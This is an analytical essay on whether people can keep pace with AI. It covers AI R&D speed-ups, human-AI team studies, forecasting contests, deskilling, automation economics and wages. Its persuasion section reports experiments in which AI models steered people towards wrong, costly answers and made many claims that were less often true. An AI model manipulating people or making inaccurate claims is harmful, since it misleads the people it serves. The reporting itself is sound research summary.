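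Experiments impose a stricter limit. One NanoGPT training run takes about 85 seconds, so an agent could do a thousand in a day, using the results of each to design the next. If an experiment takes a month, nobody can do more than twelve in a row in a year, no matter how many copies are thinking about the results. Copies can run many experiments at the same time, but those experiments can't build on each other's results. Amodei also accepts that the response time of the physical world may slow down the fast AI he describes.

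Experiments in AI research also use the same chips that the copies run on. In METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost. If the share was 80%, making the agent's own computation free would have cut the total by only a fifth. METR expects a better set-up to waste less on experiments, but some trade-off would remain, because chips running AI researchers can't run their experiments at the same time.

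### Do more researchers mean faster progress?

The history of computer chips suggests that research needs more and more people to keep up its pace. *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* discusses a period in which computing power per dollar rose a millionfold, while the labour needed to sustain that progress rose 18-fold. Some people conclude that progress will eventually stop.

Shulman draws the opposite conclusion for a world in which AI does the research. Better chips would then mean more researchers, so a millionfold gain in computing would increase their number by far more than the 18-fold rise that progress required. This is a good answer to the claim that ideas will run out because nobody can supply enough researchers. It is weaker if progress is limited by something else, such as chip factories or time for experiments, which extra researchers don't directly supply.

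The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports those conclusions.

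A doubling is large for a whole field of research, but some of the work that goes into it has increased much more. METR's earlier note on costs mentions an eightfold rise in the lines of code that Anthropic's staff added to its software. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but if coding had taken 57% of researchers' time and become eight times faster, Amdahl's law would give a doubling overall. The limits on copying would then be real, but not tight enough to stop rapid progress.

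### Copies still have to be paid for

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running each copy costs money. Denain and colleagues use a price of $10 per million tokens of GPT-5's output. At that price, an instance that produces 100 tokens a second costs $3.60 an hour, not counting the text it reads. A task that takes a software engineer an hour, at $50 to $100 in wages, costs $1 to $10 when a model does it.

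When prices are low, people use more. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. At that rate, even a rich company has to choose which work is worth running a thousand copies for. Sotala, following the economist Robin Hanson, expects owners to keep adding copies until the last one earns only what its hardware costs.

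The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether agents manage longer tasks only because companies spend more on each attempt. If costs rose faster than task length, the best agents would be getting more expensive relative to people. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this with METR's data and finds no such rise. Even with spending on each task capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost, time horizons double about every three months. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, work that costs $23,000 today would cost under $1,800 in a year.

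### What a living person could never gain

Some of Sotala's advantages have a rough human equivalent, while others are out of reach for anyone with a living brain.

| What software can do | The nearest a living person can come |
|---|---|
| Start a copy that has all its skills | Teach someone for years |
| Return to a saved, rested state | Sleep |
| Receive a new skill as a file | Practise, perhaps with better feedback from an implant |
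| Run many times faster on better hardware | Use better tools and become quicker with practice |
| Spread across a warehouse of machines | Use notes and computers, or perhaps add some brain tissue |
| Work with copies that share its goals exactly | Rely on contracts, supervision and trust |
| Have its designers remove a bias | Learn about the bias and use a checklist |

Copying is the clearest example of an AI advantage that no drug, gene or implant would give humans. An engineer still couldn't duplicate herself, and her children wouldn't inherit her knowledge. Large gains in speed are almost as hard to achieve, because a brain can only work as fast as its neurons fire and pass signals. Only whole brain emulation might remove both limits.

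Augmentation could help more with the last rows of the table. People already use statistics and checklists to reduce their biases, and work together on things none of them could do alone. A drug that kept people alert for longer would slightly narrow their gap with machines, which don't get tired.

She can also get some of the benefit of copying by having AI instances work for her, but keeping track of them is difficult. If a thousand instances each gave her a 10,000-word report every day, she could read about 11 reports in eight hours. An enhancement that doubled her reading speed would raise that to about 23, and she would still have to trust the other 977 or find another way to check them.

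## Do people working with AI outperform AI working alone?

A person who directs AI agents adds something only if she and the agents do better together than the agents would alone. This test, which chess players tried first, is harder to pass than whether AI makes her more productive, and it determines whether better tools can keep people level with AI.

### Human-computer chess

In June 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought he had lost his advantage in calculating tactics, because the machines now did that for both players.

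Later "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any mix of people and computers. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won one of these tournaments, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at checking chess programs against each other and choosing which lines of play to examine further. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with a computer could matter more than a strong player or a powerful machine.

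The Elo ratings collected by AI Impacts help explain why such teams worked. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. In 2006 the best program was only 51 points above the best human player, who could therefore expect to score about 0.43. The partners were nearly equal and had different weaknesses, since programs rarely missed a tactic but people planned better over the long term. By 2020 the gap was 676 points and the expected score was 0.02. A person who disagreed with the program was by then almost always wrong.

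Some observers think people stopped contributing to human-computer chess teams around 2013. Kasparov was still defending such teams in 2017, but that year a program playing alone won a freestyle tournament and the best team with a human member came third. People therefore remained useful partners for perhaps 15 to 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. Any advantage they still have would now be hard to detect, because nearly every game is a draw in top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move.

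### Better than the person, worse than the AI

Most work may not follow the same pattern as chess, which has an exact score and no hidden information. The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It covers the 74 papers, out of 5,126 considered, that reported how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together.

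To combine accuracy scores, error rates and quality ratings, the three researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*:

$$g\approx\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{team}}-\bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the team's average score and the average it is compared with, and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. (The full formula also has a small correction for small samples.)

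| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

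AI clearly helped people. If scores follow a bell curve, the effect size (*g* = 0.64) puts the average human-AI team above about 74% of people working alone. But the average team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, such as possible diagnoses. In creative tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI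 each made the whole decision, and the person then picked the final answer.

The average is a poor guide to any particular job because results varied enormously, and about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The review also left out jobs that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, which could be where teams are most valuable. Its standard is also strict, because an employer who has to choose between a person and an AI in advance may pick the wrong one. Finally, the experiments are old, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks, which would move those tasks from the fifth row of the table to the last.

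### How a person makes the answer worse

Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability *a*, and a person decides whether to accept it. She changes a share *u* of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects a share *r* of its wrong answers. The team is right with probability

$$a(1-u)+(1-a)r$$

This is higher than *a* only if

$$\frac{r}{u}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A person who reviews an AI's answers improves on its accuracy only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. If the AI is right 73% of the time, she has to be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 99.

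In one experiment in the meta-analysis, people worked with an AI that was exactly 73% accurate, and the teams did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. On telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people alone scored 55% and teams 69%. The AI improved people's performance by 14 points, but they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. They must have rejected at least 5% of its correct ones. On naming birds from photographs, people alone scored 81% and teams 90%, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

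Doctors can fail to benefit from good AI advice, and they can also follow bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 either ignored good advice or did not know how to get it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would follow bad advice by planting errors in half of the AI's recommendations to one group. That group's accuracy was 73%, against 85% for doctors who received unaltered advice. All 44 doctors had been trained to use AI, so training alone did not protect them.

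People without medical training can do even worse, because they don't know what to tell the AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong in ten imagined medical situations. Models given the full description named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Users left out important details, and sometimes didn't pick the right condition even when a model mentioned it. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

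### What helps

Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answer and having it state how confident it is, did not improve team performance in the meta-analysis. Dividing the work in advance, so that the AI does only the parts it is better at, is more promising, but only three of the 106 experiments tested this, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

Another approach is to collect the person's answer and the AI's separately and then combine them, so the person doesn't have to decide whether to trust the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that did this with over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors alone or models alone, because the two make different errors.

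A person can improve such a combination even if she is worse than the AI. Suppose both estimate a number, neither tends to guess too high or too low, her typical error is *k* times as large as the AI's, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The plain average of the two estimates beats the AI alone when

$$k^2+2\rho k<3$$

If a person's errors are independent of the AI's, averaging their two estimates improves on the AI alone even when the person's typical error is up to 1.7 times as large as the AI's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 1.3. Someone less accurate than that could still help if their estimate were given less weight. But this method needs a person to produce a full answer without help, which gives up most of the time that AI saves.

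### Programming

Most trials with programmers compare people who have AI with people who don't. *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability* (Turner, 2026) reports that AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26% in three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. But in a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well and took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, AI seemed to save time, but the estimate was unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

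Writing code faster doesn't guarantee more finished software. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study, reported in October, in which the time people spent reviewing AI's code cancelled out the gains from producing it.

None of these studies had an AI do the same work alone. *AppSci-Bench* made that comparison, though only roughly, and people with a coding assistant usually outperformed the AI. This fits the pattern for creative tasks, since building software for a client involves many open-ended choices.

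### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly beat trained people, especially teams, at geopolitical forecasting, and in 2025 this seemed likely to hold. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on yes-or-no questions, using each team's median forecast. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would arise by chance 93.5% of the time.

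This is close to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, except for the questions. According to Metaculus, the spring contest covered 17 categories, including sport and cryptocurrencies as well as elections and geopolitics. One typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver. Even with a tie across all the categories, either side could have been ahead on elections or wars. The human and bot teams also had only 99 questions in common.

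Individual professionals still do well. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The comparison of teams is more reliable, because when many individuals are ranked, it is more likely that someone reaches the top by luck.

The Metaculus Cup's questions fit the prediction better, but its human opponents fit it less well. The Cup asks about 50 questions, some on elections and wars, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot led the summer Cup on August 20, 2026, with people second and third. When the Cup ended in September, AI systems held the top two places. AFP reported that no AI had won it before.

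People enter the Cup as individuals, so the result doesn't show that AI can beat a trained team. A high rank in a large field can also mislead. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a simple bot that came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup. It was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions, so nearly all the people it beat had barely taken part. Winning outright is far more impressive, although luck plays a part with about 50 questions.

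A third test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. On its index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable every year.

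AI has therefore caught up with trained forecasters but has not clearly overtaken their teams, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still holds for now. Matching trained forecasters is already enough to change who does the forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI can answer any number of questions at little cost.

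People may keep an advantage for longer on less standard questions, such as conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens (for example, a market crash if a certain party wins an election). About a year ago AI was significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, and experts told Alexander that it probably still trails top superforecasters. Both people and AI have been bad at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI solved one in that time.

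In the spring contest, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The two teams evidently made different errors, so an average of their forecasts might be more accurate than either team's alone. But adding members does not always help. In the summer contest, the ten best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points. Adding a person who forecasts much worse than the best bots could likewise lower a team's accuracy.

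### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, in a passage quoted in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The largest experiments measure changes in opinion rather than action. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, but those claims were then less often true. The experiments compared models with each other and with written messages, but not with human persuaders.

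Smaller experiments have compared AI with human persuaders. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people took part in debates. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. The human debaters were not trained persuaders. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues tested GPT-4's political messages against those of persuasion experts in an experiment with 4,955 people. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts', and more persuasive on some issues.

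*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) came closest to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. Participants were paid for correct quiz answers while a persuader steered them towards either the right answer or a wrong one, so following bad advice cost them money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people more often than the human persuaders did, towards both right and wrong answers. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants offered a cash bonus, the stakes were small, and people who followed bad advice thought they were helping themselves.

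This prediction looks weaker than the one about forecasting, because models from 2025 and earlier already match or beat the people they are tested against. But nobody has run a large test of whether a current model beats professional persuaders at getting people to do something they know requires a large sacrifice.

### Losing the skill to check

People need skill of their own to correct an AI's mistakes, and using AI may weaken that skill. Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students in high-school mathematics classes. Students who had GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it (recounted in Gao, 2025, *Artificial or Human Intelligence?*). Many seem to have copied its answers, including arithmetic mistakes they should have caught. A third group used a version that gave hints but not solutions. Their practice scores rose 127%,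 and their exam scores did not fall significantly. Part of the practice gain may have come from the correct solutions the researchers had given this version, since plain GPT-4 got about half of the problems wrong.

Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to work with a software library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. People who asked the AI to explain things did better than people who had it write everything. The experiment did not test whether the gap would last.

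There is less evidence that people who use AI lose skills they already have than that they fail to learn new ones. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared 1,443 examinations but was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload might explain some of the drop.

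The best-known study provides weaker evidence. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays. Turner reports that those who used a language model showed less engagement and performed worse once they lost access to it. Only 54 people took part, and only 18 returned for the session in which they switched methods. Lower engagement is also expected when a tool does some of the work.

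Harford says much of the value of a forecast comes from the thinking that goes into it. He cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised. Someone who only reads an AI's forecast would miss that benefit.

Gao explains why people might choose not to learn even if AI doesn't affect their brains. In his model, an AI solves problems up to a certain difficulty with probability *p* and can't solve harder ones. A student who learns to solve a problem the AI can attempt gains only when the AI is wrong, so the skill is worth 1 − *p* times what it would be without AI. Learning to solve a problem the AI can't solve keeps its full value but takes more effort. Students therefore split into a group who know less than the AI and a group who know more, with a gap between the two groups.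 As the AI becomes more accurate, more students join the first group. Students who overestimate its accuracy learn even less, but teachers can counter this by giving more weight to work done without AI.

In Gao's model, a student gets only a hundredth of the usual benefit from learning to solve problems that an AI gets right 99% of the time. But checking that AI's answers takes far more skill than checking those of an AI that is right 73% of the time. To avoid lowering the 99% AI's accuracy, a person must be at least 99 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right answer to a wrong one.

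## When does a person's skill still limit the result?

Skill at the one part of a job that AI can't do becomes more valuable as AI gets better at the rest. Suppose a job takes an engineer 100 minutes, and AI learns to do 90 minutes of that work 100 times faster. That part now takes 54 seconds, but she still spends 10 minutes on the remainder. By Amdahl's law, the whole job gets only about 9 times faster.

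| Who does what | Minutes per job | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer does everything | 100 | 1 |
| AI does 90% of the job, 100 times faster | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| The same, with the AI's speed doubled | 10.45 | 9.6 |
| The same, with the engineer's speed doubled instead | 5.9 | 16.9 |
| AI does the whole job, 100 times faster | 1 | 100 |

Before AI, an enhancement that doubled the engineer's speed would have let her finish about 5 more jobs in an eight-hour day. With AI doing 90% of each job, the same enhancement lets her finish 37 more. Once AI does the last stage too, the enhancement makes no difference.

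In the table, the AI waits for her to finish. If it instead started the next job while she worked on this one, her 10 minutes would be the only limit on how many jobs get done, and a faster AI would not increase that number.

### Where people hold up the work

Programming now resembles the middle of the table. Another engineer usually reads new code before it goes into a product, and agents write code faster than people can read it. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that over a year at Meta, changes per developer rose 51% and lines of code per change rose 106%, which together imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and reviewers in some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

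A much broader study, by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, followed 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) gives figures from a Harvard working paper that appears to be the same study. At firms using coding agents, code volume rose by up to 30%, but review time rose by 49%. Reviewers also formally asked for changes nearly twice as often, up from 13%. The firms presumably chose whether to use agents, so some of the difference may have other causes.

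Having AI review the code doesn't seem to be enough to help people keep up. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and people with the most code to review may be the most likely to try AI. Human reviewers were focusing more on broader questions, such as whether a change was well designed and did what its author intended.

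OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. People already do less of some kinds of work. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, apparently because agents are good at this work, and one team stopped holding them.

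### O-ring automation

Amdahl's law is about time, but a person's skill also affects the quality of the work. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. He named his theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the qualities of the steps multiply, so an excellent step adds little if another is terrible.

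Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to AI. A worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks, and machines take over *k* of them. The output is

$$Y=\theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

where θ is the quality of the machines' work and *a* is the quality the worker achieves per hour she spends on a task.

In a job with two tasks, an eight-hour day and *a* = 1, a worker on her own spends four hours on each task and produces 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine does one task as well as she did, she can spend all eight hours on the other, and output doubles to 4 × 8 = 32. If the machine improves to a quality of 8, output reaches 8 × 8 = 64, and the firm still can't produce anything without her. But if the machine can also do the second task at a quality of 8, output is 64 with or without her.

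The model assumes that the worker's hours are fixed, that she is equally good at every task, and that a machine delivers a set quality for a set rent. It also assumes that quality is proportional to time, which is doubtful, since a lawyer who spends twice as long preparing for a negotiation rarely gets twice as good a deal. If extra time brings diminishing returns, workers would gain less from concentrating on fewer tasks.

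Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when a job's tasks depend on each other, adding up the share that AI can do overstates how many workers it will displace. They also find that firms may automate several tasks at once even if machines improve smoothly. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a post on the aleximas newsletter, explains why the last task is especially attractive to automate. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm that automates one of a worker's 20 tasks still has to employ her for the other 19, but a firm that automates the only one left saves her entire wage. A reader commenting on the post concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

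The post therefore expresses more concern about truck drivers than about management consultants, even though AI can help with far more of a consultant's work. A consultant has seven or eight tasks that depend on each other, while a long-haul driver mostly has one.

A worker whose output rises can still lose her job if demand doesn't rise as much. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* discusses Dario Amodei's remark in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". Everyone could stay employed if lower prices and better service attracted enough new business. In the engineer's case, customers would have to want 9.2 times as many jobs done. If they wanted only twice as many, her firm would need about 22% of its engineers.

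Pay also depends on which tasks are left. Gans cites work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks. When software takes over a clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people can do it, and wages may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part of a job instead, more people can do the rest, and wages may fall.

A person can lose a step to AI even if she does it better. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a series of steps and find that a firm may save money by giving AI an unbroken run of them, including some that people do better. One likely reason is that a person in the middle of the run would have to read the AI's work and then hand the task back. In their data, AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones.

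People sometimes have reason to keep doing work that AI could do. *Workflows and Automation* considers tasks that help a worker stay good at related ones. Automating the first few of these tasks may add little output, because the worker still does some of them for practice. For example, some programmers write code partly so that they can review it well.

### The cost of replacing a person

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what people would earn once AI could do every task. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which he defines as the know-how to turn computing power into any kind of useful work, so a finite amount of computing can replace an hour of anyone's work. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit and that markets are competitive. In his model, AI can do physical work by controlling machines, and enough computing can make up for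 any missing human touch.

Under these assumptions, a person's hourly wage *w* eventually has a ceiling:

$$w\le A\,\alpha$$

Here α is the computing needed to replace an hour of the most computationally demanding work she can do, and *A* is what one more unit of computing would produce elsewhere. If the computing that replaces her hour costs $40, no employer will pay her more than that. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall 13-fold a year, and one more year at that rate would lower the ceiling on her hourly wage to about $3, although Restrepo assumes that such improvements eventually stop.

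Restrepo divides work into two kinds. "Bottleneck" work, such as producing energy or doing science, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. "Supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts, doesn't. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it so cheaply, at wages below the ceiling, that using computers isn't worthwhile.

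The path to this point depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, AI takes over gradually and wages change smoothly. If computing is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate a worker's last task, she can earn a large premium for being the only one who can do it. Her wage drops suddenly to the ceiling when someone works out how to automate it.

Other economists expect the last tasks to take a long time to automate. Notes published by Princeton (2026) describe a model by Jones and Tonetti in which output depends heavily on its weakest links, because doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. In their model, AI may still cause explosive growth, but only after a 75-year delay. That estimate is no more reliable than the model's assumptions about how quickly the remaining tasks become automatable, and Restrepo's results would still apply after the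 delay.

### Comparative advantage

Economists' standard answer to the fear that AI will leave people with nothing to do is comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the gains depend on what each gives up by producing one thing instead of another.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 60 reports or settle 6 complaints, while a person can write one report or settle one complaint. The AI is faster at both. But it could write 10 reports in the time it takes to settle one complaint, while the person could write only one in the time she takes to settle one. The firm therefore gets more done if she settles complaints and the AI writes reports.

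This gives her work to do, but not necessarily a decent wage. Her hour saves the AI 10 minutes. If the AI costs $3.60 an hour, like the GPT-5 instance priced earlier, her hour is worth at most 60 cents. If computing were so scarce that the AI cost $600 an hour, her hour would be worth up to $100. Optimism about wages therefore depends on computing staying expensive, or on people staying much better than AI at something.

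Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* is optimistic, pointing out that new tasks for people have so far appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. Sceptics reply with the example of horses. *on comparative advantage and agi*, a LessWrong post, notes that people still keep horses, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. *agi will not make labor worthless*, a forum post on the optimistic side, answers that horses can't use new technology, and that people who own AI will spend some of their gains on things other people make. It still accepts that comparative advantage guarantees people work but doesn't guarantee enough pay to live on.

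Restrepo is more hopeful about total wages. He proves that they can't fall below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. As he acknowledges, the proof fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy. It also covers workers only as a group, so individuals could still lose a lot. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of this happening at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

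Comparative advantage does even less to guarantee people influence. Workers have bargaining power partly because their employers lose something when they walk out, and the firm employing the woman who settles complaints could lose just 60 cents an hour if she left. Restrepo says that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI, "we would not be missed". In his model, labour's share of income falls towards zero even though wages don't. People would have to get influence from owning things, voting or holding office.

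### Which stages may stay human?

Setting goals is the stage people most often expect to keep. Part of it is deciding what one wants, which takes no special skill. An owner can tell an AI that she wants her firm to make safer cars, and being cleverer wouldn't give her more right to say so. Choosing the projects most likely to make cars safer does take skill, and AI could become better at it. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs argue in *Transformative AI and Firms* that firms can most easily hand over tasks with a measurable objective, so work that is hard to measure may become the limit. But they also expect very capable AI to affect executives' decisions. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what coding agents produced in August.

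Checking results is a bottleneck now, but firms are already handing it to AI. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom called review the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. About 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review the agents' own code. Only 26% were very confident that they understood changes made by AI as thoroughly as those made by people. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so it had an interest in these answers. Still, a good human reviewer might catch mistakes that an agent misses in its own code.

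Physical work is harder to replace because it needs a machine as well as intelligence. Replacing a plumber means paying for a robot and the energy to run it, so a plumber's wage ceiling could stay high after an analyst's has collapsed. But this doesn't protect all physical work. Companies already run self-driving trucks on limited routes, and some warehouses outside the United States operate around the clock with very few people.

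Customers may also prefer a person. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study that put about 46% of tasks in a "green-light" category for automation, and a similar share in categories where some human involvement was preferred. Restrepo doubts that such preferences would last if AI became much better. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the world's best therapists and was always available. His argument is strong when people want a result, such as less anxiety, but weaker for a live concert, where the human performer is part of what the audience pays for.

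Restrepo's wage ceiling doesn't apply to roles that the law reserves for people, because no amount of computing can legally replace them. But the skill of the person in such a role may still not matter. Say AI can do an engineer's 100-minute job in one minute, but the law requires her signature. If she spends 10 minutes checking the work before she signs, the job gets done about 9 times faster, and a quicker or more careful engineer would make a real difference. If she signs in six seconds without reading, it gets done about 91 times faster, but anyone with a licence could do her part.

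## How much could human minds be improved, and how soon?

While the engineer still does the last tenth of each job, doubling her speed would be very valuable. No known enhancement, meaning augmentation that improves the mind itself, comes close to doubling a healthy adult's speed. Drugs and brain stimulation act quickly but do little. Choosing or editing embryos could do more, but only for people not yet born. Whole brain emulation might do the most, but it is the furthest from working.

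### Drugs and brain stimulation

Stimulants such as methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, raise the levels of dopamine and noradrenaline between brain cells, which helps people stay alert and keep working. In 2020 Roberts and colleagues pooled 47 studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate improved scores on mental tests by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 3 points on the scale of an IQ test, and modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, by 0.12. Amphetamine had no significant effect. The benefit lasts only until the drug wears off.

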